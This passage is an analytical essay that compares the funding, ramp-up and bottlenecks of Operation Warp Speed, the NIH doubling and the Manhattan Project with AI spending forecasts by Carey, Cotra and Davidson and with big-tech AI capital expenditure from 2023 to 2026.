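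Most research spending goes on salaries, so extra money can also raise the price of research, as it did when the Manhattan Project competed for scarce scientists. Goolsbee (1998) tested this with American survey data on pay in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

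A simple model shows why the supply of people matters. Suppose the whole budget goes on salaries, and a 1% rise in pay attracts ε% more researchers. If the budget grows by a factor of g, then

pay grows by a factor of g^(1/(1+ε))

the number of researchers grows by a factor of g^(ε/(1+ε))

If the supply of researchers is fixed, ε is zero, so doubling the budget doubles pay and adds no researchers. If ε is 0.5, the same doubling raises pay by 59% and the number of researchers by 26%. If ε is 2, it raises pay by 26% and the number of researchers by 59%. ε usually rises over time, because higher pay can attract students to the field and scientists from abroad.

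Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effect of research funding may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher pay for scientists as more research. Public funding also raises what companies without government contracts have to pay scientists, so it can reduce private research.

The NIH doubling only partly fits this account. Prices in biomedical research rose faster than consumer prices, so the budget's real growth was 66% when adjusted with the biomedical index, compared with 76% using consumer prices. The extra funding may have pushed up costs, although these prices could have risen faster anyway. The supply of researchers also responded. Much of the growth in postdocs came from scientists born abroad, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

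Public research can be a good investment even when it raises wages. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified all the significant changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies since the Second World War. They found that increases outside defence led in the long run to more innovation and higher business productivity, with an implied return of 140 to 210%. Because they measured the effects of the money Congress appropriated, their estimate should already account for any part that went into higher pay. Goolsbee's result is most useful for judging the first years of a surge, when few new scientists have had time to train.

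### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Seven months later, American regulators authorised the first vaccine. In *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the vaccine companies moved so fast.

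The first two vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In these vaccines, the protein is the spike that the virus uses to enter human cells. The recipient's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers did not need to grow the virus, which saved time and avoided a safety risk.

The science behind the mRNA vaccines was much older than the programme. *How Did We Get Here* traces it from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first mRNA vaccines, which French scientists made in 1993. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* credits decades of research on making mRNA more stable and on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells. Researchers knew which protein to target because they had studied the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

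Private investors had paid for much of the development. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, BioNTech and Moderna, the two companies behind the mRNA vaccines, had each spent about ten years on research without bringing a product to market. BioNTech lost about €180 million before tax in 2019 alone.

The commitment lag was therefore about four months counting from January 2020, when researchers began work on a vaccine for the new virus, or 27 years counting from the first mRNA vaccines. The four-month figure is right for the response to Covid, but it would mislead anyone planning a programme without similar earlier research to build on.

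### Buying vaccines before they worked

The government began funding some companies in March 2020, before Operation Warp Speed was named. By November it had awarded six companies $12.8 billion for an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). That is about $21 a dose, including some development costs. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

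Operation Warp Speed pursued parallel routes, as the Manhattan Project had, by backing six vaccines that used three technologies. It paid five of the companies for some development work. From Pfizer, BioNTech's partner, it only ordered finished doses, so officials knew less about its factories.

*Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection* lists early orders for 100 million doses each from Pfizer, at $1.95 billion on 22 July, and Moderna, at $2.48 billion on 11 August. The Moderna price seems to include research support. *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs* lists nearly $1 billion of research aid separately and puts the order at up to $1.5 billion. On that basis, Moderna's vaccine cost at most $15 a dose, less than Pfizer's $19.50.

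Advance orders made it reasonable to manufacture a vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked, much as the Manhattan Project had built factories before their designs were settled. If a company makes $1 billion worth of doses during trials of a vaccine that has a 40% chance of failing, the expected waste is $400 million. Few companies would risk that for a head start of a few months. A government facing hundreds of thousands of deaths had good reason to take that risk, although its contracts limited what it would owe if a vaccine failed.

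### What could overlap and what had to wait

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, partly because the later stages cost the most. They test a vaccine in animals, then give it to a small group of volunteers to check its safety (phase 1), then to a larger group (phase 2), and finally to a group that can number in the thousands (phase 3).

Warp Speed companies overlapped many stages of vaccine development. At least half began phase 1 trials before finishing certain animal studies. Some relied on earlier results from vaccines that used the same technology, and one had more than ten safety studies of such vaccines. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1. One company said it spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data before moving on, instead of the usual six months. Another chose a dose that was likely to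 work instead of spending time finding the smallest effective one.

Other steps still had to happen in sequence. All six companies collected early safety and immune-response data from a small number of people before starting a large trial. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines each needed two doses, three or four weeks apart. Regulators then relied on a median of about two months of follow-up to look for side effects. Dosing and follow-up together took about three months for a typical participant, and more money could not have shortened them without weakening the evidence.

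Researchers can't tell whether a vaccine works until enough people in the trial catch the disease, but enrolling more participants could shorten this wait. Suppose they need 150 infections and 0.5% of unvaccinated participants become infected each month. With 15,000 unvaccinated people, they would wait two months, and with 30,000 only one. A severe outbreak has the same effect, so the pandemic helped the trials finish sooner.

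Regulators did shorten the safety follow-up. A full licence typically requires at least six months of data, whereas an emergency authorisation needed about two, on the grounds that most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. But even a trial of the usual size would be too small to detect very rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one in a million people, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated participants has only about a 2% chance of including a case.

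In April 2021, after millions of Americans had received a Covid vaccine, federal health agencies recommended pausing the use of Janssen's because six of its recipients had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot.

### From authorisation to supply

Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in their trials. Less than a year had passed since scientists sequenced the virus's genome, and no earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast in the United States.

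Production was slower than planned. The companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million goal. GAO found that most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic. Too few plants could fill sterile vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Experienced managers were also hard to find.

Officials responded with methods similar to those Groves had used on the Manhattan Project. They gave priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the programme asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control. By 27 March 2021 the government had distributed about 181 million doses. Early production made doses available sooner, but not enough to supply the whole country on the day of authorisation.

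Three of the six vaccines had emergency authorisation by then. Sanofi, the slowest, had only begun a phase 2 trial in February. If the government had backed only Sanofi, it would have had no vaccine that spring, however much it spent.

### The four programmes compared

| | Apollo | Energy research | NIH doubling | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First Soviet human spaceflight, 1961 | Oil embargo, 1973 | Campaign in Congress, no single event | Covid-19 pandemic |
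| Commitment lag | 3.5 years from Sputnik | About a year from the embargo to the first new agency | No clear starting date | 4 months from the start of vaccine research |
| Ramp | From first studies to $3.0 billion a year in about 5 years | Probably well below tenfold | Almost 2 times in 5 years | From nothing to about $13 billion committed within a year |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.1% | About 0.2% for the whole agency | About 0.07% |
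| Main bottleneck | Developing and testing the vehicles | Competing with cheap oil | Permanent jobs and stable grants | Trial follow-up, then manufacturing |
| Result | Landing in 1969 | No single goal to test; Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in 1986 | Little visible change in output | Two vaccines in 2020, but production behind its goal |

The NIH share is based on a GDP of about $11.5 trillion in 2003. The Warp Speed share is based on a 2020 GDP of $20 trillion, the figure implied by Levin and Maas's numbers. It counts money the government had committed, including some it had not yet spent.

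Spending on Warp Speed peaked at the smallest share of GDP, yet the programme produced the fastest result, so share of GDP is a poor guide to how soon a programme will succeed. The comparison makes Warp Speed look faster than it was, because earlier research had solved many of the hardest problems. Apollo's engineers had to design and build most of their vehicles after the decision to go to the Moon.

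By Stine's criteria, Warp Speed also resembles Apollo much more than the energy programme does. The pandemic was an immediate threat, regulators could check whether a vaccine worked, and the government was the main customer. The NIH doubling had none of these features. Its supporters set a target for the budget itself, which the agency met by spending the money, whether or not more discoveries followed.

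The programmes also left different commitments behind. The government could stop ordering vaccines once it had enough, and NASA could stop flying to the Moon. But a scientist who trained during the NIH doubling might need grants for another 30 years, and Congress had approved the extra money only one year at a time.

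## An early AI surge and the first forecasts based on wartime spending, 1983–2023

The first American crash programme for AI was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas describe its aim as what people would now call AGI, but it ended without achieving that.

They interpret it as a sprint that began too early. DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would involve, and in effect mistook an open scientific problem for one that engineers could solve.

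DARPA's $100 million was about 0.002% of American GDP, which was roughly $5 trillion in the late 1980s. That was a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, but even a larger budget could not have bought the amount of computing that modern AI uses. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $12 million to train. If the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, the same training would have cost about $300 trillion in 1983, or some 80 years of American GDP. This rules out only the route to capable AI that developers eventually took.

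### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas asked how to tell whether a sprint would be premature. They look at the problem's surface area, meaning how much of it money can affect, which they expect to grow as a field matures. Before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, nobody had properly formulated the problem of AI, so money could hardly affect it. At the other extreme, scientists have answered every question and only the purchasing remains. The runway begins somewhere in between, at the point where a project the size of the Manhattan Project could do a decade or more of work in about three and a half years, as the atomic project did, or at most eight, as Apollo did.

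Even a vast budget in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, as they claim, but 1935 is an early deadline. With many more physicists in the field, someone might have recognised fission when Fermi first split uranium in 1934, instead of four years later. Spending before the path to a technology is clear can therefore make it clear sooner, even if it cannot produce the technology itself.

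A project can also begin a rapid build-up without knowing every technical step, as the Manhattan Project did before its scientists learned that the plutonium bomb would need implosion.

Levin and Maas list six signs that a field is nearing the runway:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved each one.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more data, computing and training time.
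- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
- Several approaches to each obstacle can proceed in parallel.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- People with inside knowledge start to act as if much more money would help.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2020

Levin and Maas thought AI was most likely approaching a "runway", the point at which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up progress, but had not reached it because some basic discoveries about intelligence were still missing.

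They also considered the possibility that AI was already on the runway, in which case developers could reach AGI by building much larger versions of systems like GPT-3. The United States or China could then have overtaken OpenAI by spending aggressively, but the two countries had either not noticed the opportunity or started in secret.

Their third scenario has no runway. One cheap discovery suddenly makes AGI possible on existing computers, so a huge budget never becomes especially useful.

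They gave the third scenario less weight because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics experiments had all needed large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence of how rarely a single discovery is enough, because a goal that needs only one discovery never becomes a megaproject. The five examples were also all successes, while the Strategic Computing Initiative, which did not succeed, appears only in a footnote.

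To choose between the first two scenarios, Levin and Maas looked at how informed people were spending their money. No AI laboratory had an annual budget of several billion dollars. Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI was spread over several years. Five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on R&D, so they reasoned that a laboratory with a convincing plan for AGI would have attracted far more money. Governments showed no sign of a sprint either.

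This evidence soon changed. By 2024, OpenAI alone was spending billions of dollars a year on computing for R&D. Levin and Maas had written that a laboratory which suddenly attracts vastly more funding has probably found ways to use it. By that test, AI now looks much closer to the runway, or already on it. But the test is not very reliable, because investors may be paying for profitable products that fall well short of AGI, and DARPA's experience shows that an expert funder can misjudge a field for ten years.

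They also expected governments to change their minds abruptly. As long as no amount of money can buy AGI, a government loses little by cooperating with its rivals. Once a sprint looks feasible, each government has to assume that its rivals have noticed too, so it may start first even if it is unsure about the science. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific forecast of a government project.

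Levin and Maas argued that governments could afford a sprint, pointing out that the F-35 fighter will cost the United States about $16 billion a year over 60 years. They wrongly assumed that private companies could not afford one.

### A ceiling from wartime budgets

Other forecasters used the atomic and lunar programmes to estimate the most that anyone would spend on AI. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford to continue a trend that OpenAI had just published. The computing used in the largest AI experiment had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every 3.5 months.

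The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of these experiments rose a little more slowly than their size. Carey calculated that the cost rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the largest experiment, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. He then assumed that the US government would spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on a single experiment:

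tenfold increases needed = log₁₀($200 billion ÷ $10 million) ≈ 4.3

time to the ceiling = 4.3 × (1.1 to 1.4 years) ≈ 5 to 6 years

He set the limit for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on R&D in a year, and thought they would reach it in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper could add another three or four years, so he concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years.

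The calculation contains two mistakes. The 1% comes from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who divided three years of Manhattan Project spending by the GDP of 1945 alone. The peak share was 0.4%, which would put the ceiling at $80 billion. Carey also treated 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting the second mistake gives 4.5 to 5.5 years to reach $200 billion.

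Neither mistake matters much, because costs were growing so fast. Lowering the ceiling from $200 billion to $80 billion brings the end of the trend forward by only five or six months. A bigger problem is that Carey compared a whole programme with a single experiment. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP paid for everything, including failed methods and housing, whereas an AI developer needs money for staff and trial runs on top of the experiment itself. A project that spent 1% of GDP on one experiment would cost considerably more than 1% in total.

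The ceiling mattered to Carey because it determined which milestones AI could reach. By a mid-range estimate, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 3,800 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero used. At the 2018 growth rate, developers would reach that amount in three and a half years, just before private money ran out. Carey was very unsure whether that much computing would be enough for AGI.

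The trend had already ended by then, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a note written about three years after OpenAI's post. Costs also stopped rising for a time. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) cites an estimate of about $10 million for Google's PaLM, the largest published training run as of July 2022. AlphaGo Zero had cost about the same, whereas Carey's growth rates imply at least $7 billion by 2022. This outcome was consistent with Carey's forecast, since he had described his dates as upper bounds and warned that the growth could stop sooner, but the growth stopped long before anyone reached the limit of what they could afford.

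### Cotra's spending path

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar ceiling in a much more detailed forecast. She used the human brain and its evolution as guides to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when someone could afford that much computing.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's spending assumptions. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. Spending would then grow more slowly until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. After that it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

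Cotra derived the $100 billion from the finances of large technology companies. They held $50–100 billion in cash, their market values were about ten times that, and she thought they could borrow up to half their market value. A company worth $1 trillion could therefore raise about $500 billion for an AI project. If a fifth of that paid for computing in the final training run (her range was a tenth to a half), the run would cost $100 billion.

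Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Hadshar gives the doubling time as 2 years in one place and 2.5 in another. The 2040 run would cost $181 billion at the faster rate and $64 billion at the slower one.

Cotra judged how much the private sector could spend on AI better than Carey or Levin and Maas, who compared AI spending with corporate R&D budgets. Investors will finance far more than a company's R&D budget if they expect revenue in return, and much of what AI developers buy is equipment and buildings.

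A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much this assumption affected the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, how much the largest AI experiment would cost. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, doubling every 8.4 years after that, which implies only about $300 million in 2050. Many had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, while those who gave higher figures tended to start from company budgets or earlier megaprojects.

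Hadshar and her colleagues put the superforecasters' medians for spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model. This moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending was the largest cause.

By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than $35 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra's $1 billion was closer to the truth, although she had become less confident in it after technology shares fell in 2022. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's final training runs for released models cost about $500 million in total in 2024.

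Cotra's spending path may prove too low after 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion, and projects $200 billion for the leading system in June 2030 if growth continues. If such a machine lasts four years and a training run occupies it for four months, the run uses up a twelfth of the hardware's cost, or about $17 billion in 2030. Cotra's path gives about $4 billion for that year.

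### Davidson's "wake up"

Cotra assumed spending would rise smoothly. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a point at which governments, investors and large companies "wake up" to what AI is worth. Until then, he expected them to invest tens of billions of dollars a year in a technology that could add tens of trillions to annual GDP.

His main question was how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress by "effective compute":

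effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could perform 20% of the tasks. In his model, investment would speed up when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. He modelled the speed-up as a permanently faster growth rate instead of a single jump, and worried that leaving out a jump in hardware research made his forecast too cautious.

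To estimate how quickly the world could make more chips, he looked for industries that had expanded under strong demand. His *Takeoff speeds report* gives these growth rates:

| Reference case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 4–12 years |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14–29% | 2.4–5 years |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 1.5–3.5 years |
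| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time one takes to build | 14–35% | 2–5 years |

Davidson settled on a growth rate of 22%, a doubling about every three years. American munitions output grew at up to 80%, but from a lower base. He thought chips would be harder to expand than munitions because their supply chain is more complicated and governments could not simply convert other factories. The rates are continuous, so 22% means growth of about 25% over a full year.

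This is far slower than the Manhattan Project's ramp, but munitions are a better comparison because the project was small enough to draw workers and materials from the rest of the war economy. There is no larger chip industry from which the world's chipmakers could draw in the same way.

A single training run can grow much faster, because one developer can take chips from other users. Davidson estimated that the largest run's share of the world's computing could grow 10- to 100-fold by 2030. He gave the example of one buyer acquiring most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia.

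Davidson's figures for how quickly the largest training run's share of chips would grow are inconsistent. In one place he says the share triples every year and gives a growth rate of 72%, but a continuous rate of 72% only doubles it. If the share grows at 75%, spending on the largest run grows at a continuous rate of 97%, or about 2.6-fold a year. Spending then rises tenfold in under two and a half years, which is fast enough to count as a mobilisation. Once the share reaches its maximum, spending growth drops back to 22%, and the next tenfold rise takes more than ten years. Davidson capped spending on one run at about 1% of world GDP, roughly four times Cotra's limit.

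He also used American research after the Second World War as a guide to how fast spending on chip research could grow. Defence R&D grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space R&D grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. He assumed 17% for chips. Past data suggested that each doubling of cumulative research spending had made computing about 36 times cheaper, or roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. But cumulative spending had built up over decades, so faster growth in annual spending would raise its growth rate only slowly. If annual spending suddenly grew at 17% instead of 5%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth.

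In a simple version of Davidson's calculation, rising investment alone would take AI from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about eight years. His full model also included AI speeding up AI research, and once he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median estimate for this was three years. His median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model.

Investment seems to have accelerated earlier than he assumed. He estimated that automating 1% of tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP, so 6% would add about $3 trillion. Companies had announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project by early 2025, when AI was almost certainly adding far less than $3 trillion a year. The comparison isn't exact, because his threshold concerns what AI could do after a year of adjustment, which may be much more than what people actually use it for.

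Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), which relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, judges Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts "pretty close" on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Both underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Mainly for this reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

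Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on general AI to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this benchmark. She also said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

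## The rise in AI spending, 2023–2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2023 and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.3% of American GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. But even in its fastest year, the companies' spending has grown far more slowly than the Manhattan Project's did in 1943.

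### Capex by year

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Multiple of the previous year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | – | 0.5% |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 1.7 | 0.9% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 2026 (company guidance) | $720–740 billion | 1.8 | 2.3% |

The 2023 figure is a rounded sum from the companies' annual reports. The 2024 figure is calculated from an investor's tally of company results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives $410 billion for 2025. The shares are based on a GDP of $27.7 trillion in 2023, $29.2 trillion in 2024, $30.5 trillion in 2025 and a projected $32 trillion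 in 2026.

One can check Amazon's part against its own accounts. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex, so subtracting it from operating cash flow gives the capex. For the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported an operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and a free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion:

$168.3 billion + $42.4 billion = $210.7 billion

The same subtraction for earlier years, using Amazon's annual results, gives $77.7 billion for 2024 and $128.3 billion for 2025.

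Published totals differ mainly because some include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants record much like purchases. Fitzgerald's total, which includes them, is more than $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), gives $496.7 billion, apparently without leases, up 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier. Leases probably also explain why Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, gives only $370 billion for 2025.

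The companies raised their spending plans during 2026. In January they expected to spend about $640 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. In July Amazon added $20 billion to its plan and Alphabet announced a similar increase. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late.

Subtracting what each company had spent by September from its October guidance gives the amount left for the last quarter:

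| Company | January guidance | October guidance | Spent, January–September | Left for the fourth quarter | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $176 billion | $44 billion | $76 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion | $63–73 billion | $51 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $118 billion | $52 billion | $45 billion |
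| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $86 billion | $49–59 billion | $35 billion |

Amazon's figures exclude finance leases. To meet their guidance, three of the four companies would have to raise their quarterly spending, while Amazon would have to cut its own by about 40%. Amazon may therefore exceed its plan, or it may have paid some bills early. If all four meet their guidance, their combined spending in the fourth quarter will be about the same as in the third.

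### A larger share, slower growth

The atomic project and the AI build-up differ in opposite directions on the two main measures:

| | Manhattan Project | AI capex of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of GDP | 0.4% (1944) | 2.3% (2026) |
| Growth in the first year | 21.4 times (1943) | 1.7 times (2024) |
| Growth in the second year | 2.7 times (1944) | 1.6 times (2025) |
| Growth in the third year | 0.65 times (1945) | 1.8 times (2026) |

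Between 2023 and 2026 the four companies' capex rose 4.9-fold, doubling about every 16 months, whereas the atomic project's spending doubled every 3.3 months on the way to its peak. The companies' total capex does not yet meet the tenfold standard for a mobilisation.

Much of this difference comes from the starting level of spending. The Manhattan Project began with almost nothing, whereas the four companies were already spending 0.5% of American GDP in 2023, a larger share than the project reached at its peak. If they had matched the project's first-year multiple, they would have spent $3.2 trillion in 2024, or 11% of GDP, and no industry could have supplied that much equipment.

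AI spending is growing faster than Manhattan Project spending did, measured by the share of GDP added each year. The Manhattan Project went from almost nothing to 0.4% of GDP in two years. In 2026 alone, the four companies are increasing their spending by nearly one percentage point of GDP, more than twice the project's peak share. Their spending has also kept growing for longer, since atomic spending was already falling in its third year.

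Individual AI developers have increased their spending faster than the companies that build their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are about 13 months apart, so the spending doubled roughly every five months. At that rate it rises tenfold in a year and a half, which meets the threshold. Spending on the atomic project still grew faster, and Anthropic started from a low base.

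### What the total includes

The four companies' capex overstates their spending on AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). That is 65%, although he gives the share as 73%.

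Even the cloud portion is not all for AI, since the same data centres also run websites and databases. The companies cannot easily separate spending on AI from spending on these older services. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of the older services.

A rough correction is to assume that ordinary spending would have stayed at its 2023 level of $150 billion. Subtracting that from each later year leaves $100 billion in 2024, $260 billion in 2025 and about $580 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 1.8% of GDP, still more than four times the atomic project's share. Spending then grows by a factor of 2.6 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026, closer to the atomic project's 2.7 in 1944 but far below its 21.4 in 1943. This method counts some ordinary cloud growth as AI spending and leaves out any AI equipment the companies were already buying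 in 2023.

The total also leaves out other large buyers. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which relays a Reuters analysis, includes Oracle and gives a total of $556.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026. This is about $60 billion more than the four-company total of $496.7 billion, which suggests that Oracle spent about that much. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, planned to spend $88.1 billion in the year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. If Oracle continued at the same rate, adding both companies would bring the 2026 total to about $900 billion, or 2.8% of GDP, although SpaceX spends some of its money on rockets.

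The companies also report their capex worldwide, and they build some of their data centres outside the United States. American investment statistics cover only investment inside the country, though they include computers that every other kind of business buys. In early 2026, Apricitas reported annual rates of more than $42 billion for data-centre construction and $270 billion for computers and related equipment, which together come to about 1% of GDP.

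Apricitas uses a much larger figure, 3.5% of GDP, to argue that the AI boom far exceeds the Manhattan Project and Apollo. That conclusion also holds on narrower measures, but the 3.5% is a poor measure of AI because it includes more than $750 billion of investment in software of all kinds, such as payroll systems and games.

Most of the computers are imported, mainly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. This doesn't reduce the amount American buyers spend, but it means the boom uses fewer American workers and factories than its share of GDP suggests. In the third quarter of 2025, AI investment minus imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to annualised economic growth of 4.4%. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, did nearly all its building and manufacturing in the United States. The four companies' 2026 capex is about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

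Rising prices also inflate the growth figures. The price of computer memory more than tripled in the year before Apricitas wrote, so part of the increase in spending bought no additional equipment.

### Short-lived equipment

AI chips lose their value quickly. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centres, whose parts last 7 to 40 years. At Microsoft, about 75% of capex now goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half the year before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results.

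Suppose 70% of the four companies' capex in 2026 buys equipment that lasts six years. Then

0.7 × $730 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $85 billion a year

is the cost of replacing that one year's purchases as they wear out. This is almost 0.3% of GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share, and it would add no capacity. The government could cut atomic spending sharply once it had built Oak Ridge and Hanford. If AI companies cut theirs as deeply, they would begin to lose computing capacity within a few years, although newer chips might do the same work for less money.

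### AI development alone

The closest equivalent to the Manhattan Project's budget, which paid to create a weapon, is what AI developers spend on research and on training new models. Much AI capital spending instead pays for computers that answer customers' questions.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. In 2025 about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill went on research and training. If that proportion still held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $24 billion a year on research and training. Three developers of that size would spend $72 billion a year and five would spend $120 billion, or between 0.2% and 0.4% of GDP.

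On this narrower measure, AI development takes about the same share of the economy as the atomic bomb did, or somewhat less. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them spend as much as Anthropic, and the share that goes to research may have fallen as Anthropic's sales grew. The estimate also leaves out researchers' pay and treats computing as a rental cost spread over several years, whereas two-thirds of the atomic budget went to building plants that the project paid for at once.

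Spending on AI infrastructure is six times as large as the Manhattan Project, but spending on the effort to build more capable AI, including AGI, probably is not.

### Revenue and outside money

AI developers' revenue has grown faster than capex, but the figures are less reliable. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales projected over a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to unaudited figures from its finance chief (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). It was nearly $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's was more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a single unnamed source (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*).

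If these reports are right, the two developers together had annualised revenue of about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the four companies' planned capex. The two amounts overlap because the developers pay much of their revenue to cloud companies.

Cloud sales are also growing more slowly than the spending that supports them. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion. Microsoft's Azure sales rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The four companies' capex rose 84% over the same year. Such a gap is normal when companies build ahead of demand, but it cannot continue indefinitely.

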